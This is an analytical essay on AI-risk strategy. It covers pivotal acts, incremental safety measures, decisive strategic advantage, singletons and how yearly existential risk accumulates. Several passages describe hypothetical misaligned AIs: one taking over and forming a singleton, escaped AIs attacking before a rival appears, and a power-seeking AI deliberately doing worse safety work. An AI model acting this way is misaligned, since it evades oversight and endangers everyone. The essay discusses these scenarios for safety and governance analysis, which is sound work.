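Bensinger answered that people can't use general rules about complex systems to determine whether AGI is an exception to them. Anyone who relies on such rules will still rely on them if AGI is an exception, and in that case everyone dies. He also argued that the rarity of pivotal acts in history doesn't show that one is unnecessary. If humanity must either carry out a pivotal act or die, that rarity is a reason to expect death.

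In the discussion under Critch's essay, a critic suggested that MIRI's staff expect both the danger from AI and any rescue from it to come suddenly because they have a general tendency to expect abrupt change. Bensinger replied that the second belief follows from the first, because people will have to respond quickly if the danger arrives quickly. He expects it to arrive quickly because he thinks AGI is an invention that at some point starts working, and that general intelligence applies widely once it does. An AI that is an excellent physicist could probably learn chemistry, because the two subjects need much of the same thinking, just as a machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones.

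The nuclear analogy has some force as a starting assumption, but Bensinger seems right that it can't outweigh specific evidence about how AI develops. His own specific claims are open to the same evidence. In 2022 he claimed that the language model GPT-3 was not an early version of AGI. MIRI later admitted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. This counts a little against him, since it suggests that developers can get a long way by improving systems of a familiar kind.

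Steady progress could still produce sudden danger. A river that rises by the same amount every hour can flood a town suddenly when it tops the levee. An AI's chance of overpowering humanity could likewise stay near zero through years of gradual improvement and then rise quickly. The critic's argument therefore requires both gradual progress and defenses that improve at least as fast as AI does.

### Christiano's alternative

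In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the notion of a pivotal act by an AI misguided and describes three ways aligned AIs could reduce the danger from unaligned ones. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and consume what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities to gain money, computers or influence that nobody has yet taken and that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

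Christiano expects these gains to come before the worst danger. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that suddenly overpowers humanity with molecular-scale machines. Christiano thinks that by the time any AI can do this, other AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research and development, giving defenders far better technology than people have today. He also expects that AIs able to double the pace of AI research could greatly speed up alignment research by proposing ideas, finding problems and suggesting repairs. People could check much of this work, because in almost every field recognizing a good solution is easier than finding one.

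Some free energy is hard to consume safely. An aligned AI can use up a profitable trade by making it, or close a security hole by repairing the software, but it has no comparable way to use up the opportunity to start an engineered pandemic. Defenders would instead need vaccines, protective equipment and early detection, which might cost much more than the attack. Christiano's third mechanism is therefore weakest where attacking is much easier than defending.

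He also thinks Yudkowsky underrates ordinary politics. A government policy that restricted access to powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival. The comparison is limited, because such a policy wouldn't guarantee survival.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on several points that make his own alternative look less reassuring. He thinks there may be no strong consensus about catastrophic AI until systems already pose a meaningful risk every year, and that even with a consensus, the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he thought humanity had an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the Covid-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. He also agrees that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures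 won't force them to solve it. This weakens the hope that market forces will drive much of the progress on alignment. He says he gives most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky without argument.

In 2026 he held that developers should probably slow down now so that they can stop later, which fits this mixture. He still doesn't rely on a single act, but he also doesn't assume that AI research assistants will make everything safe if development continues at full speed.

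Christiano and Yudkowsky both think that when the situation looks hopeless, it is better to maximize the log odds of success than to assume some convenient source of hope. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so gains that multiply the odds add up. A rise from 10% to 90% is worth about 110 rises from 50% to 51%. On this scale, a step's value is proportional to its size, with no extra value for being as large as a pivotal act. The remaining disagreement is about whether anybody can find 110 small steps that really are improvements.

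### Carlsmith's thousand cuts

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives a more developed account of where such steps might come from. Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, credits the central point to Christiano and Critch. He thinks a very large number of actions by different people and AIs could save the world even if no single one made a dramatic difference, and he calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts."

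He groups the improvements into three "security factors," which he introduced in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when necessary. A developer is in trouble when it has built AI more capable than it could handle safely.

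AI labor can affect both sides of this gap. AIs that do AI research help to build more capable AIs, which then do more research. Carlsmith wants people to start a competing cycle, in which they use AIs to improve the three factors, and the improved factors give them safe access to better AIs. This second cycle has to outpace the first or restrain it. The work of improving the factors might include alignment research, proofs that computer code is secure, forecasting, disease surveillance, and technology that lets countries check whether others are keeping an agreement.

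The plan depends on what Carlsmith calls a sweet spot, a range in which AIs are capable enough to improve the security factors radically but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. People would try to reach this range, stay in it for as long as possible, and use the AIs to do a great deal of safety work. If developers can manage only a limited pause, it would do more good here than earlier, because they would have much better AIs to work with. Carlsmith admits that people who race toward dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment may not stop.

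He lists three basic objections to his own proposal. People may not be able to tell whether an AI has done good safety work. An AI that wants power may deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks. And any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. There might also be too little time, or AIs might learn to improve AI well before they learn to do alignment research.

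The objection about takeover closely resembles Yudkowsky's argument that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns single acts. Carlsmith could accept that no safe AI can end the danger with a single act and still expect thousands of safe AIs, each doing modest work, to end it together. To rule that out, Yudkowsky would have to show that modest contributions don't accumulate, or accumulate too slowly. His observation that nobody has named a weak pivotal act doesn't establish either claim.

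*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* takes a similar approach but relies less on AI labor. It proposes a set of "plays" rather than a single plan, and suggests trying several and doing more of whatever works. The plays fall into alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. In each area, it looks for small improvements on the status quo that could noticeably raise the odds of a good outcome.

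A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out a serious gap in the simple version of his picture. Each developer has its own most capable AI and its own limit on what it can handle. Humanity's survival depends on all of them staying within their limits, and one company might do so while another goes far beyond its own. Carlsmith replied that he had mentioned the importance of multiple actors in the earlier essay and left them out of the main framework for simplicity. That is reasonable for an introduction, but it omits the feature of the problem that led Yudkowsky to pivotal acts.

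### Whether small measures add up

A participant in the discussion of Raemon's post, who was unsure whether the pivotal-act frame was right, raised a similar worry. They wrote that people have many vague plans that sound somewhat helpful but don't amount to leaving the acute risk period, and that many of these plans wouldn't work even if people combined them all. They allowed that a "constellation" of plans might succeed together. The critic who had proposed dropping the term agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan is supposed to reach, but disagreed with the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up.

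Many small steps can together remove most of a risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose people adopt fifty measures, and each removes 5% of the remaining risk. About 8% of the original risk is left (0.95^50). If the chance of an existential catastrophe was 50% at the start, it falls to a little under 4%. The first measure lowers it the most, but only from 50% to 47.5%.

This calculation assumes that every measure works on all of the risk. Now suppose that a share *q* of the risk comes from a reckless developer whom none of the measures affects. With *n* measures, the share of the original risk that remains is

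*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.95^*n*.

| Share of the risk that no measure affects | Risk remaining after 50 measures | Risk remaining after 100 measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% |

Fifty measures remove most of the risk if the reckless developer accounts for only a tenth of it. If that developer accounts for nearly all of the risk, they remove very little, and another fifty barely help.

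In the 30% row, 35% of the original risk remains after fifty measures. One more measure of the same kind would lower this by about a quarter of a percentage point. A measure that made the first fifty work on half of the reckless developer's share would lower it by about 14 points. So even someone who expects small steps to remove most of the risk should look hard for ways to reach the developers who ignore them. Such a measure would do much of what people want from a pivotal act, although it could consist of several laws and agreements.

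An example from the discussion under Critch's essay raises the same difficulty. A critic complained that Yudkowsky's definition discourages people from considering a process that would lead 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. If that process converted a fifth of the remaining careless developers every year, about 11% would still be careless after ten years, or about two out of an original twenty.

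Yudkowsky would say that two careless developers are too many, because one is enough to destroy the world. Someone who expects defense to be roughly as easy as attack could reasonably disagree, since the other eighteen developers would have aligned AIs and might well have more computers. If those eighteen can contain the other two, the process has made the world much safer. Otherwise it has mainly determined whose system causes the catastrophe, and perhaps when.

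The measures could also do better than the formula suggests, because it treats them as separate when some reinforce each other. Reliable ways to check who is training what would make a treaty easier to negotiate, and a treaty would give more developers a reason to accept the checks. Carlsmith's cycle depends on effects like this, where earlier gains make later ones larger.

### What would show whether they do

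A first test of any measure is whether it still works when a developer refuses to cooperate. Better alignment techniques protect people only from developers who use them, and safety tests inside a company need the company's permission. Securing other organizations' software and detecting new diseases early work without the developer's cooperation, and controls on chips can too, if governments enforce them. Of Christiano's three mechanisms, only alignment research needs developers willing to use it. Consuming free energy works without their cooperation, and demonstrating the risk helps against a reckless developer mainly by persuading a government to intervene. If many small measures all depend on developers' cooperation, a single developer's refusal can defeat all of them.

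Researchers could test defenses in combination as well as individually to measure whether they fail together. Suppose two systems for detecting dangerous behavior each miss 10% of test attacks. If their failures are independent, only 1% of the attacks will get past both, but if they have the same blind spot, as many as 10% could. The results would probably be too optimistic, because a capable AI would search for attacks that every defense misses, while a test can include only attacks that somebody has thought of.

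The critic's hope about market forces can also be tested. If developers want alignment because it improves their products, even companies with little interest in catastrophic risk should adopt alignment techniques, including those that matter most for very capable systems. If these companies adopt only the techniques that make an AI more pleasant to use, market forces are promoting somewhat different techniques from the ones people need.

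To assess Carlsmith's sweet spot, it is useful to compare how much AIs speed up safety work with how much they speed up AI development. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal about safety from current models, which is encouraging but doesn't show which kind of work speeds up more. If AIs tripled the speed of both, the safety work would be finished sooner, but so would the dangerous system. Researchers would also need to know how quickly other developers catch up, since time in the sweet spot is less useful if only the leader stays there.

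The most direct evidence on whether many small safety measures are enough would come from a developer that refused all of them and then lost control of a capable system. If everyone else contained the damage without that developer's help, people would have good reason to rely on the measures. They would learn less from containing a weak system than a strong one, but failing to contain a strong one could be the very catastrophe the measures are meant to prevent. People will therefore have to decide how far to trust these measures before seeing them tested against a strong system, which is the case that matters most.

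## Does ending the danger require a decisive advantage or a singleton?

Somebody has to be able to stop a reckless developer who ignores every other safety measure, and that developer might be the government of a nuclear-armed country. Anyone strong enough to do this might also be able to rule the world. Nick Bostrom's terms "decisive strategic advantage" and "singleton" help to distinguish the power to act from the power to stay in charge afterwards.

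### What Bostrom meant by a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. In his definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, including threats from inside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

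A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine if nobody else was powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allowed for singletons without a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, he would count the cultures and their values together as an agency. A moral code could also become a singleton if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. Once enough people had joined and could tell who else had, the remaining outsiders would gain by joining, so the code could spread to everyone. It would then be a singleton if it prescribed enough to coordinate what the whole world does.

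None of these has to control people's daily lives. A singleton could contain many independent groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine might only guarantee security in the background. Bostrom thought all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. On the Effective Altruism Forum's page about the concept, Pablo requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

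Bostrom didn't recommend singletons in general. When one of many states goes badly wrong, people can leave it, other states can overtake it, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no neighbors to check it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

### How an advantage could become a singleton

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other ways, that is large enough to achieve complete world domination. He thought that an AI project's chance of getting this far ahead depended largely on how quickly AI went from human level to strongly superhuman. If this transition took days, the leading project would almost certainly finish it before any other project began. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

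For comparison, he looked at six military and space technologies, including the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. The gap between the leader and its nearest rival ranged from about one month to five years. A lead of several months can be enough even if the transition takes a year. In his example, an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and only three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence at month twelve, three months before its rival starts the final, fastest stage, and can use that time to disable the rival.

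The leader might still choose not to, and Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organization might hold back. Most states wouldn't risk all their territory for a one in ten chance of gaining ten times as much. People follow moral rules, and they know that revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised. Members of the group also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then shut out the other twenty-five, and a smaller faction can do the same to them. Each of the hundred therefore has a reason to uphold the rules that prevent the first seizure.

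The United States held back from a first strike because of the harm it would do, both when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, and for some years afterwards. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening one. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes senior officers who wanted a preventive war, and President Eisenhower's objection that there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets.

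Bostrom thought these restraints would weaken as the lead grew. A country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would find a first strike much more tempting. A superintelligent AI acting for itself might lack the restraints altogether, since it could be indifferent to risk and would have no fellow conspirators. He concluded that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely than past powers to use that advantage to form a singleton.

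This argument is strongest for a lead larger than any country has ever had, and some people doubt that AI will produce one. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a LessWrong reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano wrote that a decisive advantage seemed to depend on a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities. Without one, he expected governments to confiscate a very productive AI company's assets sooner than let it seize other people's. Pimpale thinks that systems built on today's language models would take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, which makes it less likely that one project will leave the rest far behind. But Bostrom's example also takes a year, so a transition of that length doesn't rule out a decisive lead.

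### A position, an event and a lasting order

A decisive advantage is a position someone holds, a pivotal act is an event, and a singleton is a lasting order. Each can occur without the others, but people easily confuse them because all three occur in the scenario where a project builds the first powerful AGI, uses it to shut down its rivals, and stays in control.

The American nuclear monopoly may have been a decisive advantage that the United States did not exploit. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its factories to Germany, so losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. If the first commenter is right, the United States had a decisive advantage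 and let it pass without stopping other countries from building nuclear weapons.

A pivotal act can occur without anyone becoming dominant. For example, if a method of greatly enhancing human intelligence became cheap and available in every country, it could drastically improve the chance of solving alignment without changing the balance of power much.

A singleton can form gradually. Bostrom thought support for one might grow as people came to need it to solve problems that separate states couldn't. He also thought a catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. No country would need a decisive lead, and no single step would have to change humanity's prospects much. By Johannes Mayer's definition, the whole process could still count as one pivotal act.

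A misaligned AI might gain a decisive advantage and become a singleton without any pivotal act. It would end the danger from the next developer by preventing anyone from building a rival, but humanity would already have lost.

| Case | Decisive advantage | Pivotal act | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American nuclear monopoly | Possibly | No | No |
| Strong human enhancement, available everywhere | No | Potentially | No |
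| World institutions that grow by agreement | No | Not as a single event | Yes, if they become strong enough |
| A misaligned AI takes over | Yes | No | Yes |
| One project shuts down all others and keeps them shut | Probably | Yes, if people use the time well | At least over AI |

### What counts as decisive

Even when people know how a conflict ended, they disagree about what gave the winner its advantage. One member of the reading group cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions each time. Others answered that the Spaniards had many local allies and had brought diseases to which the population had no immunity. A later commenter pointed out that an AI could find human allies too. Bostrom's definition includes advantages other than technology, so it could cover all of these, but a broader definition makes it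 harder to recognize a decisive advantage before somebody has won.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which criticizes the idea that a country should try to build AGI first, applies this to competing AI systems and argues that there may be no level of capability at which an AI suddenly becomes decisive. If the levels had numbers, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind, so a country could reach every level first and never be able to dominate anyone. Military strength may also depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons, which still have to be manufactured even if the design is clever.

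Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, warns against concentrating only on AIs that could completely dominate the world. He proposes a weaker standard for measuring danger, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An earlier summary of his work, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), puts such a catastrophe at ten million or more deaths. In one of his scenarios, many escaped AIs each have a poor chance of taking over, but they attack anyway because each expects a stronger AI to appear if it waits. They do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them.

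In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) narrow the term to "decisive military advantage", which doesn't imply that the winner could go on to govern the world. They argue that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner such an advantage, and states put their survival first, then racing makes war between great powers more likely.

Pimpale finds Bostrom's definitions too broad to apply and proposes that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, by itself, halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. By this test, a disease that would kill 99% of humanity could give such an advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, because a democracy would never release it.

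The test is much easier to apply than one based on world domination, and it comes close to the looser meaning of a pivotal act. A company that could shut down all other AI projects and continue its own would have most of what Pimpale requires, even if it couldn't occupy a single country. Including the will to act is less helpful, because a change of leader could then create or remove a decisive advantage overnight without any change in weapons. People who fear a dominant power worry about such a change of leader, so ability better measures how much power ending the danger would give someone.

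### Why prevention seems to imply a singleton

The argument that ending the danger requires a decisive advantage or a singleton starts from the premise that any developer who builds an unsafe AGI could destroy the world. If so, lasting safety requires someone to detect every attempt to build one and be able to stop it. That includes attempts by the United States, China and Russia as well as by small companies, because a government could also destroy the world by mistake.

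An agency able to do this would never face a rival AGI. It would also have to be too strong for any government to dismantle, or its protection would last only until a powerful government wanted an AGI. It would therefore have a singleton's power to prevent threats to its supremacy in AI. It wouldn't need power over taxes or territory, so the argument leads to a singleton in one domain, which is much less than a world government.

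People who expect one country to win an AI race often hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, the first actor to develop superintelligence could forcibly stop all other AI programs, by threats or by war, and doing so would make its dominance permanent. The paper connects this outcome with Bostrom's singleton.

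Detecting every attempt would be hard. When the Soviet Union secretly tested a nuclear device, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that an advance in AI leaves no such trace, and the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked observers abroad. Bostrom noted that watching the best-funded projects is much easier than preventing all work everywhere, since an ordinary software company could be a front for a secret project. He wrote this when AI research needed only a personal computer. Projects that need enormous data centers are easier to find, but better algorithms could make smaller data centers sufficient.

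Stopping a nuclear-armed state by force is harder still, because it can retaliate. According to Pimpale, an attacker would have to undermine the willingness and ability of the other side's leaders to strike back, destroy their weapons first, or limit the damage those weapons would do. An AI might help with any of these, for example by locating submarines or improving missile defense. Until somebody has such an ability, using force to do what the argument requires would bring unacceptable losses.

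The difficulty of detecting and stopping attempts doesn't refute the argument. It means that either stopping them would take very great power or humanity has to find a different way to end the danger.

### Authority over AI alone

Several people have proposed limiting the dominant power to a single job. In the 2014 reading group, one commenter suggested a singleton that could only counter abrupt changes in the evolution of intelligent life. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure what a singleton with such limited ability would mean. Another commenter gave a more concrete example, an AI that lets human development continue normally unless it has to block an existential catastrophe. If somebody built a hostile AI, the protective AI would sabotage the project or contain the result, probably by interfering with the hardware and without attacking people.

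The AI in this example limits its own actions but could do much more. An AI able to disable the computers in any laboratory on Earth could also disable a government's. Everyone else's freedom would depend on its goals, or on the people who set them. They could rely on the AI to keep to its limits only if its makers had solved enough of the alignment problem.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a version for states. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), claims that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win the race, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI, and in return the United States would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits.

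The deal is weak because China has to wait until it has lost and then trust the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes Aschenbrenner for apparently assuming that China wouldn't start a preventive war, and that the United States could otherwise overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. It also warns that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. That dictator wouldn't have made the promise to leave other countries alone, and might not keep it.

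It also matters whether the enforcer obeys its own rule. If one country stops everyone else's AI research and continues its own, its lead grows, and so does its ability to interfere in everything else. That arrangement meets Pimpale's test for a decisive advantage. If the rule binds the enforcer too, nobody's AI gets further ahead, and the enforcer's authority is more likely to stay limited. The kind of halt MIRI wants is closer to this arrangement than to Aschenbrenner's.

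Even then, enforcement could reach far beyond AI. To check for hidden projects, inspectors might need to examine the computers that banks and armies use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-assisted surveillance, would keep the world stable. Nobody has a good answer, so it is too early to say that authority over AI could stay narrow.

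### Defenses that make attempts harmless

If defenses were good enough, nobody would have to stop every attempt. A country that could withstand anything a hostile AGI did would not need to control what its neighbors built. This is the most direct challenge to the argument, because it would remove the need for any supreme authority. Critch's AI immune system is partly a proposal of this kind.

Sotala's work supports one part of this hope. How dangerous an AI is depends on the defenses it meets, so an AI that could cause a terrible epidemic today might fail in a world with better protection against disease. Christiano made a similar point in 2014, when he thought a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict because the world was completely unprepared, but would have been quite surprised if that was still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. His more recent support for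 a slowdown suggests he doesn't think the world is prepared enough yet.

The defenses also have to do more than prevent a takeover, because a group too weak to dominate anyone might still be able to kill billions of people. If the defenders only stop anyone from gaining a decisive advantage, they do nothing about those with what Sotala calls a major advantage, and there would probably be many more of those.

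Strong defenses can upset the balance between countries. A country that no missile can reach can attack others without fear of retaliation, so its rivals may see the shield as preparation for war. Bostrom recounts that in 1986 President Reagan offered to share the planned American missile defenses. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, didn't believe him, since the Americans weren't even willing to share their technology for milking cows. A defense that protects everyone equally avoids this problem, and vaccines and secure software are easier to share than missile shields. Nobody has settled the technical question of whether such defenses could ever be enough against a superintelligence.

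### Acting once and handing the power back

Someone might instead use a great advantage briefly to end the danger, then give up the power. Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require the person who performs it to stay in charge.

Some abilities might exist only briefly. Pimpale distinguishes abilities that others can know about, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret. A hidden way to destroy the world's AI chips would be the second kind. Its owner could use it once, and then everyone would look for a defense. The owner would have no lasting advantage, and the danger would return when other people had replaced the chips.

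The protection lasts only if the act leaves something behind to maintain it. If that is an institution that enforces a rule, the power has moved to the institution. The United States proposed a similar transfer in the Baruch plan of 1946, offering to give up its atomic monopoly. An international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on these matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been easily outvoted. If he had accepted, the United States would no longer have held the decisive position, but the agency would have been something like a singleton over nuclear weapons.

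The act could also leave the world with defenses good enough that it no longer needs an enforcer, or with people who can solve alignment quickly. In either case, the actor could hand the power back. So a temporary act can end the danger without a singleton, but only if one of these other solutions is ready when the act ends.

Other countries would also have to believe that the actor meant to give up power. In one scenario from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the leading project offers other nuclear states small concessions so that they won't attack. They accept because they underestimate the danger, and the project uses the extra months to improve its AI in secret until it has a decisive advantage. An honest project might make the same offer. Bostrom's hundred conspirators, unlike a single ruler or an AI, have a reason to uphold shared rules, which might make a large and divided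 group more likely to keep its word.

### When the great powers stop themselves

The argument for a singleton requires that somebody be able to stop the great powers, but they might stop themselves by agreeing to do so and to inspect one another. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes this possibility, in which the nuclear states move all advanced AI development to one group of data centers, under inspections that assure each of them that nobody is secretly gaining power or stealing the AI.

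The scenario appears there as a world with many powers, because no nation has a decisive advantage. Pimpale would describe a similar arrangement, an enforceable treaty with a joint project, as giving the advantage to its leaders collectively. It might also be a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, which includes strong global norms with effective means of enforcement. All three descriptions fit. If "singleton" covers any arrangement that reliably keeps everyone from building dangerous AGI, then lasting prevention by rules requires one almost by definition, and the conclusion is much less alarming than it sounds. People fear one government, company or AI having power over all the rest, and an agreement doesn't require that.

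The agreement has to be in the interest of the countries making it. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the problem with invented payoffs. If two countries both refrain from racing, they get 3 each. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both race, they get 1 each. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.

The result changes if a lone racer might lose control of what it builds. Suppose that both countries value such a disaster at −10, and that a country racing alone has a chance *p* of causing one. Its expected payoff is then

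4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*.

This falls below 3 once *p* is more than about 7%. Each country then does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is more than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other. Reliable inspection could change those beliefs without anyone dominating.

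*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, where the outcome depends on countries' capacities, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty. A moratorium can be in a state's own interest when the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. The paper finds only limited room for such a moratorium at present, but also signs that the assessment is beginning to shift.

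These models treat each country as a single decision maker that shares the others' view of the danger. A leader who thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, or who would rather risk everyone's death than see a rival win, won't find the same agreement attractive. If that leader also has nuclear weapons, the other countries can keep bargaining, rely on their defenses, or try to become strong enough to stop the program by force, which would require something very close to a decisive strategic advantage.

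## Can the danger end, and how long must the protection last?

An agreement among the great powers, or one power strong enough to overrule the rest, might keep everyone from building an unsafe AGI this year. To end the acute risk period, something must also prevent this in every later year that an unsafe AGI could destroy the world, because even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over many years.

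### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate in year *t*, humanity survives that year with probability 1 − *h*(*t*), and its chance of surviving *T* years is the product

(1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*T*)).

If the risk of catastrophe is 5% a year, humanity has a 36% chance of surviving 20 years. If the risk is 0.1% a year, it has about the same chance, 37%, of surviving 1,000 years. Making the risk fifty times smaller therefore gives humanity about fifty times as long, but if the risk never falls further, catastrophe is still almost certain eventually.

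Delay alone does even less. If a treaty removes the hazard completely for 30 years and then lapses, and the old 5% annual risk returns for 20 years, humanity's chance of getting through is still 36%. Delay improves the long-run odds only if people use the time well.

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total. Hazards can fall toward zero too slowly to meet this condition. If the hazard is 1/2 in the second year, 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth and so on, the chance of surviving *T* years is 1/*T*, which also falls to zero. If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving forever is 50%. An act therefore ends the danger only if the hazards after it add up to a small total, because a large finite total still leaves little chance of survival.

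Nobody will know how much danger remains after a pivotal act. Suppose people think it equally likely that the act ended the danger completely and that it left a hazard of 1% a year. On those odds, humanity's chance of surviving a century is 68%, and over longer periods it falls toward 50% but never below it. In the long run, the chance of survival is roughly the chance that the protection is permanent. People would learn which is true only slowly, because surviving the first hundred years raises the probability that the act ended the danger completely only from 50% to 73%.

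### Wider accounts of a dangerous time

Other writers have described a dangerous period that humanity might survive, but most of them are concerned with more than AGI. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that civilizations on many worlds might reach. They discover the laws of nature, quickly build technology that can alter their planet, and then either limit what anyone may do or perish. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, turns this into the hypothesis that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then become low if humanity survives.

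Derek Parfit discussed the related idea that people now live at the "hinge of history," an especially influential time. A time can be influential without being very dangerous. For example, people peacefully writing a permanent world constitution would have enormous influence over the future while facing little danger of extinction.

Toby Ord uses "existential security" to mean a state beyond the danger, where existential risk "is low and stays low." He explains the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), which Michael Aird's post *What is existential security* quotes at length. Ord thinks of the total risk over the whole future as a budget that each generation should spend very carefully. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81%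 and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%.

Aird adds that the risk needn't fall forever if it is low enough to begin with. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a steady risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% by then.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls (beneficial technologies) and some gray ones (harmful or mixed), but so far no black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing even the worst crimes, the world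 can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including in a few cases a wish to destroy civilization. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

| Account | Dangers it covers | What would end the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Acute risk period | Somebody destroying the world with AGI | Nobody is able to do it any longer |
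| Time of perils | All technologies that could destroy humanity | Humanity learns to limit or manage them |
| Existential security | All existential risks, over the whole future | The total remaining risk is small |
| Vulnerable world | Any technology that devastates civilization by default | Good defenses, or much stronger policing and global governance |

MIRI's acute risk period is the narrowest of these. A successful pivotal act could end it while the time of perils continued, for example because small groups had learned to engineer pandemics. Bostrom's standard for disaster is also lower. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade, and humanity could recover from either.

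In one of Bostrom's imaginary examples, people discover that anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He says the vulnerability opens with that discovery and closes when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage from the bombs or lose the ability to make them. If neither ever happens, the world is permanently vulnerable, and its safety depends on preventing people from using that knowledge.

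He considers four ways to stabilize such a world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that catches people before they act, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise. Stopping all technological development would be close to impossible and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might lower the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because a few such people could be enough. He concludes that a general ability to stabilize the world requires both policing and global governance.

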